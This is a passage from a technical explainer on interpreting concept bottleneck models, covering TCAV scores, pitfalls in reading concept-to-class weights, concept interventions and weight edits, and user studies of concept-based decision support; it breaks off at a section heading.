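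An ordinary network has no concept-to-class weights to read. Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), instead summarises how the network responds to a concept across a class. It uses a vector $v_j$ for the concept, learned from example images, and asks whether a small step along that vector would raise the class's logit. Let $F_k$ be the part of the network that turns the features $a$ at some layer into the logit of class $k$. The TCAV score is

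$$\text{TCAV}_{kj} = \frac{\#\{x \text{ in class } k : \nabla F_k(a(x))\cdot v_j > 0\}}{\#\{x \text{ in class } k\}} .$$

A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that, for 90% of the zebra images, moving the features towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit.

The TCAV score depends only on whether each slope is positive or negative. If the slopes for five images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and −2.0, the score is 0.8, although the average slope is −0.26. The score also doesn't measure how strongly the images show the concept, so a high score doesn't mean the concept contributed much to the predictions.

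For a linear final layer, the TCAV score gives less information than the weight. The slope of the logit with respect to a concept score is $w_{kj}$ for every image, so the TCAV score would be 1 whether the weight was 0.01 or 1.0. The same is true of the last layer of an ordinary network, where the slope is $u_k\cdot v_j$ for every image. TCAV scores between 0 and 1 can arise only at earlier layers, where a concept's effect can vary between images.

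## What concept-to-class weights do not show

Ranking concepts by their weights can give an arbitrary order of importance for a class, even when the weights reproduce every prediction exactly. This is because a different row of weights may describe the same model, or another model that is just as good.

### The units of a score

A weight depends on the units of the score it multiplies, because rescaling the score changes the weight but not their product. Suppose that one concept unit outputs CLIP similarities, which vary very little, and another outputs unbounded scores:

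| Concept | Standard deviation of raw scores | Raw weight | Weight per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 0.01 | 80 | 0.8 |
| striped wing | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The raw weight for "red head" is 133 times larger, but a typical difference in "striped wing" changes the logit more. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues show the same effect in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) for the linear classifiers that produce concept vectors. When they multiplied the feature carrying the concept by 1,000, its weight shrank in proportion, and the resulting vector no longer pointed in the concept's direction.

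The remedy is to standardise the scores, as the label-free CBM does, but one standard deviation still isn't the same amount of every concept. A yes-or-no concept present in half of the photographs has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one present in 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If both have a standardised weight of 0.3, going from absent to present adds 0.6 to the logit for the common concept and 3.0 for the rare one. To find how much a concept's presence adds to the logit, a reader has to divide its standardised weight by its standard deviation.

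### Adding the same number for every class

The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_k}}{\sum_l e^{\text{logit}_l}} .$$

If every logit rises by the same amount, the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor and the probabilities stay the same. Adding one number to a concept's weight for every class has exactly this effect. In the two-species example, subtracting 0.9 from both "yellow bill" weights gives:

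| Version | Weight for A | Weight for B | Logit of A | Logit of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Shifted | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.91 | 1.21 | 0.70 |

The first row suggests that a yellow bill is strong evidence for A, and the second suggests that it is strong evidence against B. Both rows describe the same classifier, and only the difference of 1.0 between the two weights affects its predictions.

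A positive weight doesn't guarantee that a higher concept score makes the class more probable. "Red head" has weights of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. If its score rises by one standard deviation, the difference between the logits of A and B grows from 0.7 to 0.8, and the probability of B falls from 33% to 31%.

In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) study models in which each feature adds a curve to each class's logit. A linear final layer is the special case where every curve is a straight line. They plot six models with three classes and one feature. All the curves rise in one model and fall in another, yet all six models make identical predictions, because they differ only by a shift applied equally to every class. In a linear layer, such a shift preserves the ranking of the classes by their weight on a concept. When only that concept's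 score rises, the class with the largest weight on it has the largest proportional increase in probability.

A simple remedy is to subtract the average weight over all classes, which turns the "yellow bill" weights into 0.5 and −0.5. A positive weight then means that the concept favours this class more than the average class. It is also common to measure weights against one reference class, but this can hide differences between the other classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on nearly four million births in the United States, with survival and eleven causes of death as the classes. Measured against survival, the curve for every cause of death fell as birth weight rose towards 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the causes didn't differ more. The researchers then chose shifts that make each curve rise or fall with the average predicted probability of its class. In the new curves,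 the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in accidents.

The penalty used in training can also determine the shift. With two classes, the absolute values of the "yellow bill" weights add up to 1.0 in both versions, so a penalty on absolute values is the same for both. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the penalty depends on the shift. A concept in the label-free CBM has a nonzero weight for only about eight classes, so adding 0.1 to all 1,000 weights would increase the sum of absolute values by about 99. A zero weight in that model therefore means that the concept affects the class's score the same way it affects most other classes' scores. Without any penalty, the shift depends on the starting weights, because plain gradient descent on the classification loss never changes the sum of a concept's weights over the classes.

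### Concepts that rise and fall together

Suppose that "red head" and "red crown" have equal scores on every training photograph. Only the sum of their weights then matters, and the training data can't distinguish between these three models:

| Weight of "red head" | Weight of "red crown" | Logit if both scores are 2 | Logit if the head scores 2 and the crown 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
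| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −4 | 2 | 6 |

The last column could be a new photograph in which a leaf covers part of the crown. The models give different results for this photograph, and the third would also lead a reader to believe that a red crown counts against the species.

The elastic-net penalty rules out the third model, but with the settings Oikarinen and colleagues used, the penalty is only about 0.25% lower for the second model than for the first. Real scores never agree perfectly, and a tiny difference in how well they fit the training photographs can outweigh that gap. So a sparse model may keep either concept and drop the other.

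Linear regression gives a sense of the uncertainty. If two standardised scores have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of each weight is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

times what it would be without the correlation. At $\rho = 0.95$ this factor is 3.2. The standard error of the sum of the two weights, however, is 28% smaller than it would be for uncorrelated scores. It is therefore safer to group such concepts and report one total weight for the group.

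Removing concepts with similar names doesn't solve the problem, because "red head" and "white wing patch" can have nearly identical scores if the same species have both. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives an example from the CelebA face photographs, where beards and neckties appear together almost only in pictures of men. Their concept vectors point in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" also adds facial hair. A CBM that used both vectors as concept units would give them nearly the same scores, and their separate weights would mean little.

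Scores can also be redundant when no two of them look alike. If a third score always equals the sum of the first two, weights of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the same logit. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that a linear concept layer followed by a linear final layer amounts to a single linear map from features to logits. The label-free CBM for ImageNet computes 4,505 concept scores from the 2,048 features of its backbone. Each class's weights can therefore be changed in at least 2,457 independent ways, with a matching change to the constant, without changing the logit for any photograph. The penalty selects one of these equivalent sets of weights by favouring small and sparse weights, which need not be the ones a bird expert would choose.

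### Concepts that cancel noise

A well-determined weight can mislead too. Suppose that a "red head" unit responds to the redness of the head, $h$, but also to reddish evening light, $l$, and that a "sunset" unit responds only to the light:

$$s_1 = h + l, \qquad s_2 = l .$$

The light has nothing to do with the species, but the model can still use it to correct the first score. Since $s_1 - s_2 = h$, the best weights are 1 and −1. A reader looking at these weights would wrongly conclude that a sunset counts against the species as strongly as a red head counts for it. Statisticians call a variable like "sunset" a suppressor.

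Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the same example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat in place of the light. In another of their examples, the informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the uninformative channel alone has a correlation of 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, with a weight of 1 on the informative channel and 2 on the uninformative one.

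The weights of a linear model thus depend heavily on the noise it has to remove, as *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) emphasises. If the "red head" unit picked up twice as much of the evening light, the best weights would be 1 and −2, although the link between head and species would be unchanged. Standardising the scores doesn't help. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), sparsity doesn't necessarily help either, because a sparse model may need the suppressor to perform well.

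Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into a pattern, which shows how strongly each score varies with the model's output. For a single output $\hat y = \sum_j w_j s_j$, the pattern is proportional to

$$a_j = \text{Cov}(s_j, \hat y), \qquad \text{or} \qquad a = \Sigma w ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the scores. If $h$ and $l$ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the example gives

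$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and "sunset" correctly gets zero. Some other measures of importance don't pass this test. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a model with two features and finds that permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures the loss in performance, can credit the suppressor. Shuffling the "sunset" scores would indeed make the model worse, because they would no longer cancel the light.

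But a pattern can't replace the weights in an explanation of the model. Suppose that the model also has a "red crest" unit, whose score is $h$ plus some noise of its own. The first two concepts already recover $h$ perfectly, so the crest gets no weight:

| Concept | Weight | Covariance with the output |
|---|---|---|
| red head | 1 | 1 |
| sunset | −1 | 0 |
| red crest | 0 | 1 |

The weights show which scores the model uses, and the covariances show which scores tend to be high when the output is high. For standardised scores, the two generally agree only if the scores are uncorrelated. Choosing between them resembles the earlier choice between Shapley values that describe the model and those that describe the data. A class summary could show both, since a large weight with a covariance near zero is a sign of a suppressor. With several classes, the output should be the difference between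 two logits, because adding the same amount to a concept's weight for every class changes its covariance with each logit but not with the difference.

Pahde and colleagues apply the idea to concept vectors. Kim and colleagues' CAV is a list of classifier weights, while the pattern version is the difference between the average features of examples with and without the concept. To compare the two, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts whose true directions they could measure, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The pattern vectors were closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of one network, but the classifier-weight vectors better separated examples with and without the concept.

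The choice of concept vector can change a TCAV score. In one artificial example, the classifier has weights $(1, -1)$ and the concept lies along $(1, 1)$. The slope of the class score along the concept is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the concept has no effect on the class. If noise tilted the concept vector to $(1, 0.5)$, the slope would be 0.5 for every image and the TCAV score would be 1.

However, Pahde and colleagues expect the ordinary vectors to work better for the units of a post-hoc CBM, because the final layer depends on accurate detection and can still work with a tilted direction.

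### Large weights that seldom matter

A concept with a large weight has little influence on most predictions if its score hardly ever changes. Standardising makes this harder to see, because it gives every concept a standard deviation of 1. Consider two yes-or-no concepts with the same standardised weight of 0.5:

| Share of photographs with the concept | Contribution when absent | Contribution when present | Average absolute contribution |
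|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | −0.05 | 4.97 | 0.10 |

A concept that appears in only 1% of photographs can decide the prediction in those photographs, but it barely matters for the rest. Listing the average absolute contribution next to the weight shows this difference. A concept that is rare overall may still be common in one species, so the average should cover the photographs being explained.

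### How much the weights vary between good models

If several models are equally accurate, an explanation of one may not hold for the others. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform nearly as well as a reference model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied it for CBMs with linear final layers. They trained ten models with each of several methods and kept those within about 1.5 percentage points of the reference in both class and concept accuracy. For each model they listed the ten most important concepts over the whole dataset by Shapley value, then counted how many different concepts appeared on the lists, which would be 10 if the models agreed completely.

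| How the models differ | Animals (AwA2) | CIFAR-10 | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate final layers on the same concept scores | 33 | 19 | – | – |
| Different random seeds | 43 | 36 | 51 | 36 |
| Trained to use different concepts | 59 | 61 | 63 | 57 |

A dash means that no model was accurate enough. Among models that differed only in random seed, 51 bird concepts appeared in at least one model's top ten. The first row comes closest to testing the weights because its models share one concept layer, but their training also encouraged them to make different predictions.

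The models trained to differ also explain individual classes differently. One recognised beavers mainly by the absence of features such as stripes and a desert, while another relied on chewing teeth and small size. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could choose the model whose concepts they find most sensible. In a face-photograph task, one measure of unfairness between groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 among ten models of similar accuracy, so the choice of model can have practical consequences.

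These counts may overstate the instability, because a concept that moves from tenth to eleventh place counts as a change and because the rankings reflect the variation in scores as well as the weights. Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison of the largest weights in independently trained CBMs found much more agreement, but those models had only 22 concepts.

Much of the variation probably comes from the concept layer. If the concept scores are frozen, the elastic-net objective has a single best solution, and a new seed should hardly change the final layer. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a related result on hospital data. It kept the learned concepts fixed and retrained the component that selects concepts five times, and the resulting importance rankings had a rank correlation of 0.87. Learned concepts can vary much more. *Interpreting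 the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained five sparse autoencoders on the same features with different seeds and found an average similarity of only 0.16 between them, although the most strongly used concepts were almost identical.

The concept list is another source of variation. Shi and colleagues used the same prompts to generate five lists for CIFAR-100 with GPT-3.5. They matched concepts with similar meanings and divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists combined. The average was 0.48. For two lists of 890 concepts each, that means about 580 matches, so roughly a third of the concepts in each list have no counterpart in the other with which to compare weights.

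Accuracy often gives little warning of such differences. Five lists from GPT-5 changed the accuracy of a video classifier only moderately in *Concepts in Motion* (2025). In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), replacing a general concept list with one from a language model cost between two and three points. Shi and colleagues also trained two ImageNet models on the same list of concepts. One treated concepts that the labelling software hadn't looked for in an image as absent, and the other treated them as unknown. Their accuracies were 81.9% and 81.4%. When the researchers removed those concepts from the calculation, the first model's accuracy rose to 86.5% and the second's fell to 80.9%. (The removal depends on the correct class, so it is a diagnostic test and not a way to improve predictions.)

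Few studies report how much individual weights change between training runs. Oikarinen and colleagues, for instance, report a spread in accuracy of at most 0.29 points over three runs, but no spread for the weights. Designers could retrain the whole model several times on the same concept list, standardise the scores, subtract each concept's average weight over the classes, and publish the range of every weight shown in a diagram.

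### What a weight establishes

Despite these obstacles, a weight in a linear final layer gives the exact effect on a logit of changing one concept score while the others stay the same. This holds for every photograph and for changes of any size. The difference between two classes' weights likewise gives the exact effect on one class's lead over the other. If the "yellow bill" score in the two-species example rises by 2, A's lead grows from 0.7 to 2.7 and its probability from 67% to 94%, whether the weights are 1.0 and 0 or 0.1 and −0.9. The calculation also works for changes that no photograph could produce, such as a much redder crown on a head that is no redder than before.

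## Changing scores and weights to check an explanation

Someone who doubts an explanation can change part of the model's calculation and see whether the prediction responds as the explanation implies. The test depends on the level of explanation. Blurring a bird's head in the image tests what the "red head" unit responds to. Replacing that unit's score by hand, called an intervention, tests the explanation of one prediction. Editing a weight tests the rule for a class.

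### Changing one score

Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model labelled a picture of a strainer "poke bonnet", a type of hat. When they changed the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, the prediction changed to "strainer". De Santis and colleagues also corrected their model's mistaken diagnosis of a basal cell carcinoma by setting the score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to 0. The video classifier in *Concepts in Motion* allows finer edits because it scores each concept separately in each time window. It had labelled a clip of someone scooping something up as someone only pretending to. Setting the score for "pouring" to 0 in just the first window corrected the label.

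With a linear final layer, the outcome of such a test depends on the difference between the concept's weights for the two classes. In the two-species example, A leads by 0.7. "Red head" makes by far the largest contribution to A, but its weights for A and B differ by only 0.1, so its score would have to fall by seven standard deviations before B caught up. For "striped back" the difference is −0.8, so B overtakes A if the score rises from −0.5 to just over 0.375. Someone who tested the explanation by setting the "red head" score to zero would see no change in the prediction, and might wrongly conclude that the explanation had misstated the concept's contribution.

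Setting a standardised score to zero gives the picture the average score for that concept. For "a hat", this is close to the score of a picture with no hat, but only because few ImageNet pictures contain hats.

### Four kinds of mistake

Oikarinen and colleagues sort their model's errors into four types. The levels of explanation help to tell them apart:

| Type of error | How it looks | Remedy |
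|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous label | The contributions fit the picture, and the label is doubtful | None needed in the model |
| Missing concept | No concept on the list separates the two classes | Add concepts and retrain |
| Wrong concept score | A large contribution comes from something the picture doesn't show | Change the score |
| Wrong weight | The scores fit the picture, but the weights favour the wrong class | Edit the weights |

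The strainer is an example of a wrong score. A missing concept probably explains why the model confused a barn spider with a European garden spider, since people may find it hard to put such fine differences into words.

The last two types are easy to confuse, because a person has to judge from the picture whether a score is right. If a "red head" unit responds to reddish bark, its score will look correct whenever a red-headed bird is sitting on such bark. A strange weight can also be useful. In the earlier example of evening light, "sunset" had a weight of −1, which cancelled the light's effect on the "red head" score. Deleting that weight as a mistake would make the model worse.

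### Editing a weight

To correct a wrong weight, Oikarinen and colleagues start from a misclassified picture whose correct label is clear and whose concept scores look right. They list its highest-scoring concepts and look for one that matters for the correct class but not for the predicted one. For example, the model had labelled a hamper "shopping basket", and the top concepts included "a basket", "a laundry basket" and "made of rope or string". They chose "made of rope or string" because they found that hampers are more often woven. For a grasshopper labelled "cricket", they chose "a green color".

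They then add $\Delta w$ to the concept's weight for the correct class and subtract the same amount from its weight for the predicted class. The size of the change is

$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2s},$$

where $\Delta a$ is the wrong class's lead, $s$ is the concept's score, and $b$ is the lead that the correct class should have afterwards, usually between 0.2 and 2.

Suppose the bird in the two-species example is really a B. With $b = 0.2$ and the "red head" score of 2.0, the weight change is $(0.7+0.2)/4 = 0.225$. A's logit falls to 1.55 and B's rises to 1.75. "Yellow bill" has a score of only 0.1, so using it instead would require a weight change of 4.5, several times larger than any weight in the model.

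Unlike a corrected score, an edited weight affects every photograph. This edit moves the balance towards B by 0.45 for each standard deviation that the "red head" score is above average, and towards A when the score is below average. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend checking each edit on validation images.

The researchers made five edits to the ImageNet model, changing 10 of its 4.5 million weights. The edits corrected 38 predictions and broke 17, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The ten affected classes together have only 500 validation images, so the net gain of 21 correct predictions raised accuracy on those classes by 4.2 percentage points. The gain may be smaller on new images, because the researchers reported edits that had helped on the validation set.

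A sensible-looking change can also do damage that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, drew robots of two fictional types and set the rule that separates them, so the correct weights were known. The true weight for "has knees" was negative, but the concept unit detected knees no better than chance. The researchers required this weight to be at least zero, as a designer with mistaken expert knowledge might, and training set it to exactly zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and test accuracy rose. But correcting every concept score by hand now raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight before, because the final layer no longer used the knees score, the one that most often needed correcting.

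### Intervention curves

An intervention curve plots accuracy, or error, as someone corrects more scores. Koh and colleagues introduced these curves with the first CBMs, using the dataset's labels in place of a human expert. On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the part was visible. Accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several groups.

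Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird curves are optimistic, because the experiment was run as if experts made no mistakes and all birds of a species looked alike. Entering a full list of species-wide labels also comes close to giving the model the correct species.

Independently trained models gained the most from corrections. Their final layer had learned from human labels, the same kind of value a correction supplies. Jointly trained models were more accurate before corrections but gained less from them. In one x-ray model trained with very little weight on the concepts, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

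Results on Skirzyński and colleagues' robots show how much the curve depends on the concept list. The table gives the CBM's accuracy when all corrections are true. An ordinary network without concepts reaches 88% accuracy.

| Concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| 12 that annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
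| The same 12, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| 12 written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| 12 single words chosen with CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

In the second row, the problem is a missing concept. The annotators' sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Correcting scores can't add a concept that isn't on the list, so with every score corrected, the model still classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

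The last three rows use label-free CBMs, and true corrections make all of them worse. With CLIP's labels, correcting everything leaves the model barely better than chance.

How much corrections help also depends on their source. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each right about 80% of the time. Across the first two concept lists in the table, the expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's produced 11%. With the seven concepts in the true rule, the language model's corrections slightly lowered accuracy. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly across concepts, while the language model did no better than chance on knees.

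### How a true correction can do harm

The final layer may have learned to use a score for something other than the concept it is named after. In the earlier example of leakage, species A and B both have red heads, but the unit gives 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, and the final layer separates them at 0.8. A user who confirms that a B has a red head will set the score to 1, and the model will then predict A. Correctly confirming the concept for every bird would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%.

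Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this by rounding each model's own scores to yes or no and entering them as if they were corrections. Rounding changes no answer about any concept, but on the three automated concept sets it lowered accuracy by about as much as entering the true labels did. They conclude that the models relied on leaked information, which any correction erases. But part of the drop may occur simply because a final layer trained on graded scores handles yes-or-no values badly. Designers can run this test without concept labels.

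Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also found that a standard CBM's error can rise as corrections accumulate. Training requires each score to predict its concept, they argue, but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. For a yes-or-no concept it is proportional to

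$$(s_j - 3)^2 \ \text{ if the concept is present,} \qquad (s_j + 3)^2 \ \text{ if it is absent.}$$

This pulls all "present" scores towards the same value, so they can vary less between species. A correction then sets the score to 3 or −3, values close to those the final layer was trained on. With a weak or medium penalty, these models responded best to corrections. Before any corrections, a strong penalty reduced accuracy on birds to 73.5%, from 77.6% for a standard CBM. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related penalty and reports that accuracy on birds rises with every group of concepts corrected.

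In an ordinary CBM, it isn't obvious what score to enter, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues object that this ignores how the scores are distributed. The rarest bird attributes in the dataset belong to ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. If the unit ranks the photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile for such an attribute is roughly the lowest score of any bird that has it, so a correction meant to mark the attribute as definitely present marks it as barely present.

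Shi and colleagues added a fixed amount to the score of every concept labelled as present instead of replacing the score. They left the other scores unchanged. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. On birds, this corrected 61% of the errors but made 10% of the correct predictions wrong, and larger increases made more of them wrong. Adding a fixed amount preserves the differences in score between photographs, including those caused by leaked information, which may be why the method worked well on these automatically labelled concepts.

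As a control, Shi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the concepts, and accuracy fell to 81.1% and 53.5%. So the gain depends on which scores they raise. But their labelling software looks only for concepts listed for a training image's correct class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the corrections also gave the model information about the correct class.

### Combinations that never occur in training

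Correcting one score and leaving related ones alone can produce a combination that the final layer was never trained on. The earlier model had weights of 5 for "red head" and −4 for "red crown", and the two scores were always equal in training. A fully visible bird scores 2 on both and gets a logit of 2. Suppose a leaf hides the top of the bird's head, so both scores are 0, and a user who knows the bird corrects "red head" to 2 but leaves "red crown" at 0. The logit jumps to 10, five times the proper value. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the same correction would give a logit of 1, half the proper value.

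Koh and colleagues' grouping avoids the most obvious cases. If a user changes a wing from brown to red, the score for "brown wings" falls as the score for "red wings" rises. But the grouping doesn't cover concepts in different groups that happen to occur in the same species, such as a red head and a white wing patch. Some newer models learn how concepts depend on one another. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, two such designs responded better to corrections than the standard CBM.

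### Corrections on unfamiliar photographs

Corrections should be most useful when a photograph is hard for the model to classify but a person can still recognize what it shows. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by adding random specks to test images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, correcting every concept raised a CEM's accuracy from 80.1% to 90.6%. On the noisy images, it raised accuracy from 32.9% to only 75.3%. With the same corrections, a plain CBM reached 89.3% on both clean and noisy images.

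The CBM's two results had to be equal because once a person has set every score, nothing from the photograph reaches the final layer. In a CEM, a correction only chooses between the vectors for "present" and "absent", and the model still computes both from the noisy photograph. The researchers call the resulting damage leakage poisoning. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a related pattern on ordinary photographs. Correct values helped a CEM less than they helped a plain CBM, and deliberately wrong values harmed it less than they harmed a model designed to reduce bypassing.

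Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise called MixCEM. Each vector has a constant part and a part computed from the photograph, and the model multiplies the second part by $1 - H(p)$. $H(p)$ is the uncertainty of the concept's predicted probability $p$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even chance. The model keeps 53% of the second part at $p = 0.9$ and only 3% at $p = 0.6$. Noise makes concept predictions less certain, so the model keeps less of the part that the noise has damaged. On the face photographs with six concepts, correcting all six concepts gave 69.2% accuracy on clean images and 62.5% on noisy ones.

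### Corrections and the meaning of a score

A correction overwrites the concept unit's output, so it can't test how the unit produced that output. With independent training, the final layer learns only from human labels. If a designer replaced all of such a CBM's concept units with random ones, its accuracy once all concepts were corrected would be exactly the same. The end of an intervention curve, where all concepts have been corrected, therefore measures the final layer and the concept list. Even a perfect result there is no evidence that the units are well grounded.

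Zeroing the score for "a hat" showed that this score was responsible for the answer "poke bonnet", but not what in the picture of a strainer had raised the score to 2.70. It might have been the rounded shape or the rim, and finding out would require changing the picture.

A correction also changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept itself. Koh and colleagues suppose, for example, that swelling often accompanies knee arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the model's swelling score could still improve its grading of the arthritis, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee wouldn't change the arthritis.

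## What people learn from each kind of explanation

Editing scores and weights tests an explanation against the model, but only user studies can show whether it helps the person reading it. In most of these studies, people see only one level of explanation, and results for one level may not carry over to another.

### Names of concept units

Oikarinen and colleagues had crowd workers rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the names of their ImageNet model's units matched each unit's top images. The average was 3.91. As a baseline, workers also rated the 2,048 units in the original network's last hidden layer, which CLIP-Dissect had named automatically, and these averaged 3.65. Four of the researchers also rated a sample of both kinds without knowing which was which. Their averages were lower, at 3.66 and 3.30, but they too rated the new model's units higher.

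The comparison tests names as well as units, because a label-free unit learns to match a name chosen in advance, while the baseline units got the best available name afterwards. Participants also didn't have to predict how a unit would respond to a new photograph, which would be a harder and more useful test.

### Decisions with a list of detected concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concepts help people make better decisions. They ran two studies with 705 participants in total after exclusions. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people identified birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them, so someone who always copied it would score 80%.

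The researchers assigned participants to four conditions. One group worked unaided, one saw the model's label, one saw the label and the detected concepts, and one could also edit the concepts and watch the label change. Each model had six concepts, shown as boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. Participants' accuracy was:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right |
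|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided participants, but neither did significantly better than the label-only group. Even the best groups scored only about three points above the 80% they could have reached by copying the model.

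Participants saw no scores or contributions. However, the instructions for the two concept groups listed which class each concept predicts (a striped chest for the Savannah sparrow, for instance), which in effect gave them the sign of each weight. The other groups saw three example photographs of each species but no such list. Part of the concept groups' advantage may therefore come from the list, which would help people identify birds even without a model. A group given the list but no model output would have helped to separate the effect of the list from that of the explanations.

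Explanations should be most valuable when the model is wrong. With emails, participants who saw fixed concepts correctly classified 68% of the items the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label, a difference that was just significant. In the sparrow study, there is no sign that merely looking at the concepts helped people catch a wrong identification. The study's averages imply that unaided participants correctly identified roughly 69% of the birds the model got wrong, compared with about 55% for the label-only group, 50% for the fixed-concept group and 60% for the group with editable concepts. None of these differences is significant, and each person saw only two such birds.

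### People who edited and people who didn't

Participants with editable boxes mostly used them as intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. The email concepts were vaguer (one was "operational tone"), and two of the researchers, labelling independently, agreed on them only 74% of the time, compared with 90% for the sparrow concepts.

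Editing was associated with better answers only for the birds. Participants classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they changed at least one box and 79% when they changed none, compared with 82% and 83% of emails. The sparrow model was well suited to editing because its final layer identified all 59 test birds when given the correct values of all six concepts. A participant who set every box correctly should therefore usually have seen the right species.

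About a third of the participants who could edit never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). Excluding them raises sparrow accuracy in the editable condition from 83% to 86%, which is significantly higher than in the label-only group. It also raises accuracy on the birds the model got wrong from 60% to 65%.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. Once the non-editors are left out, the groups are no longer randomly assigned, because the label-only group still includes its less motivated members. The researchers doubt that self-selection explains the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. But their regressions do show some improvement with emails, where the odds of a correct answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds with no support. With sparrows, they rose from 1.98 to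 2.69 times.

A comparison within the group of editors is better evidence. Their odds of a correct answer were about 2.9 times higher on birds where they changed a box than on birds where they didn't, after adjusting for differences between people and between birds. Even this doesn't prove that editing caused the higher odds, since people may edit more readily when they already feel sure of the species.

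The sparrow study also excluded 209 of its 551 recruits, 196 of them for failing attention checks. Of those 196, 130 were in the unaided group. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it is.

Seeing concepts didn't increase trust in the model. In both studies, participants who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a human novice. That may be sensible, since they had just found mistakes in the model's concepts. But such mistakes can also lead people to reject good advice. When the model named the right sparrow, participants with fixed boxes tended to follow it less often as the number of wrongly detected concepts rose, while those with editable boxes didn't. The difference between the two trends was barely significant, and neither trend was significant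 on its own.

### How many concepts people can use

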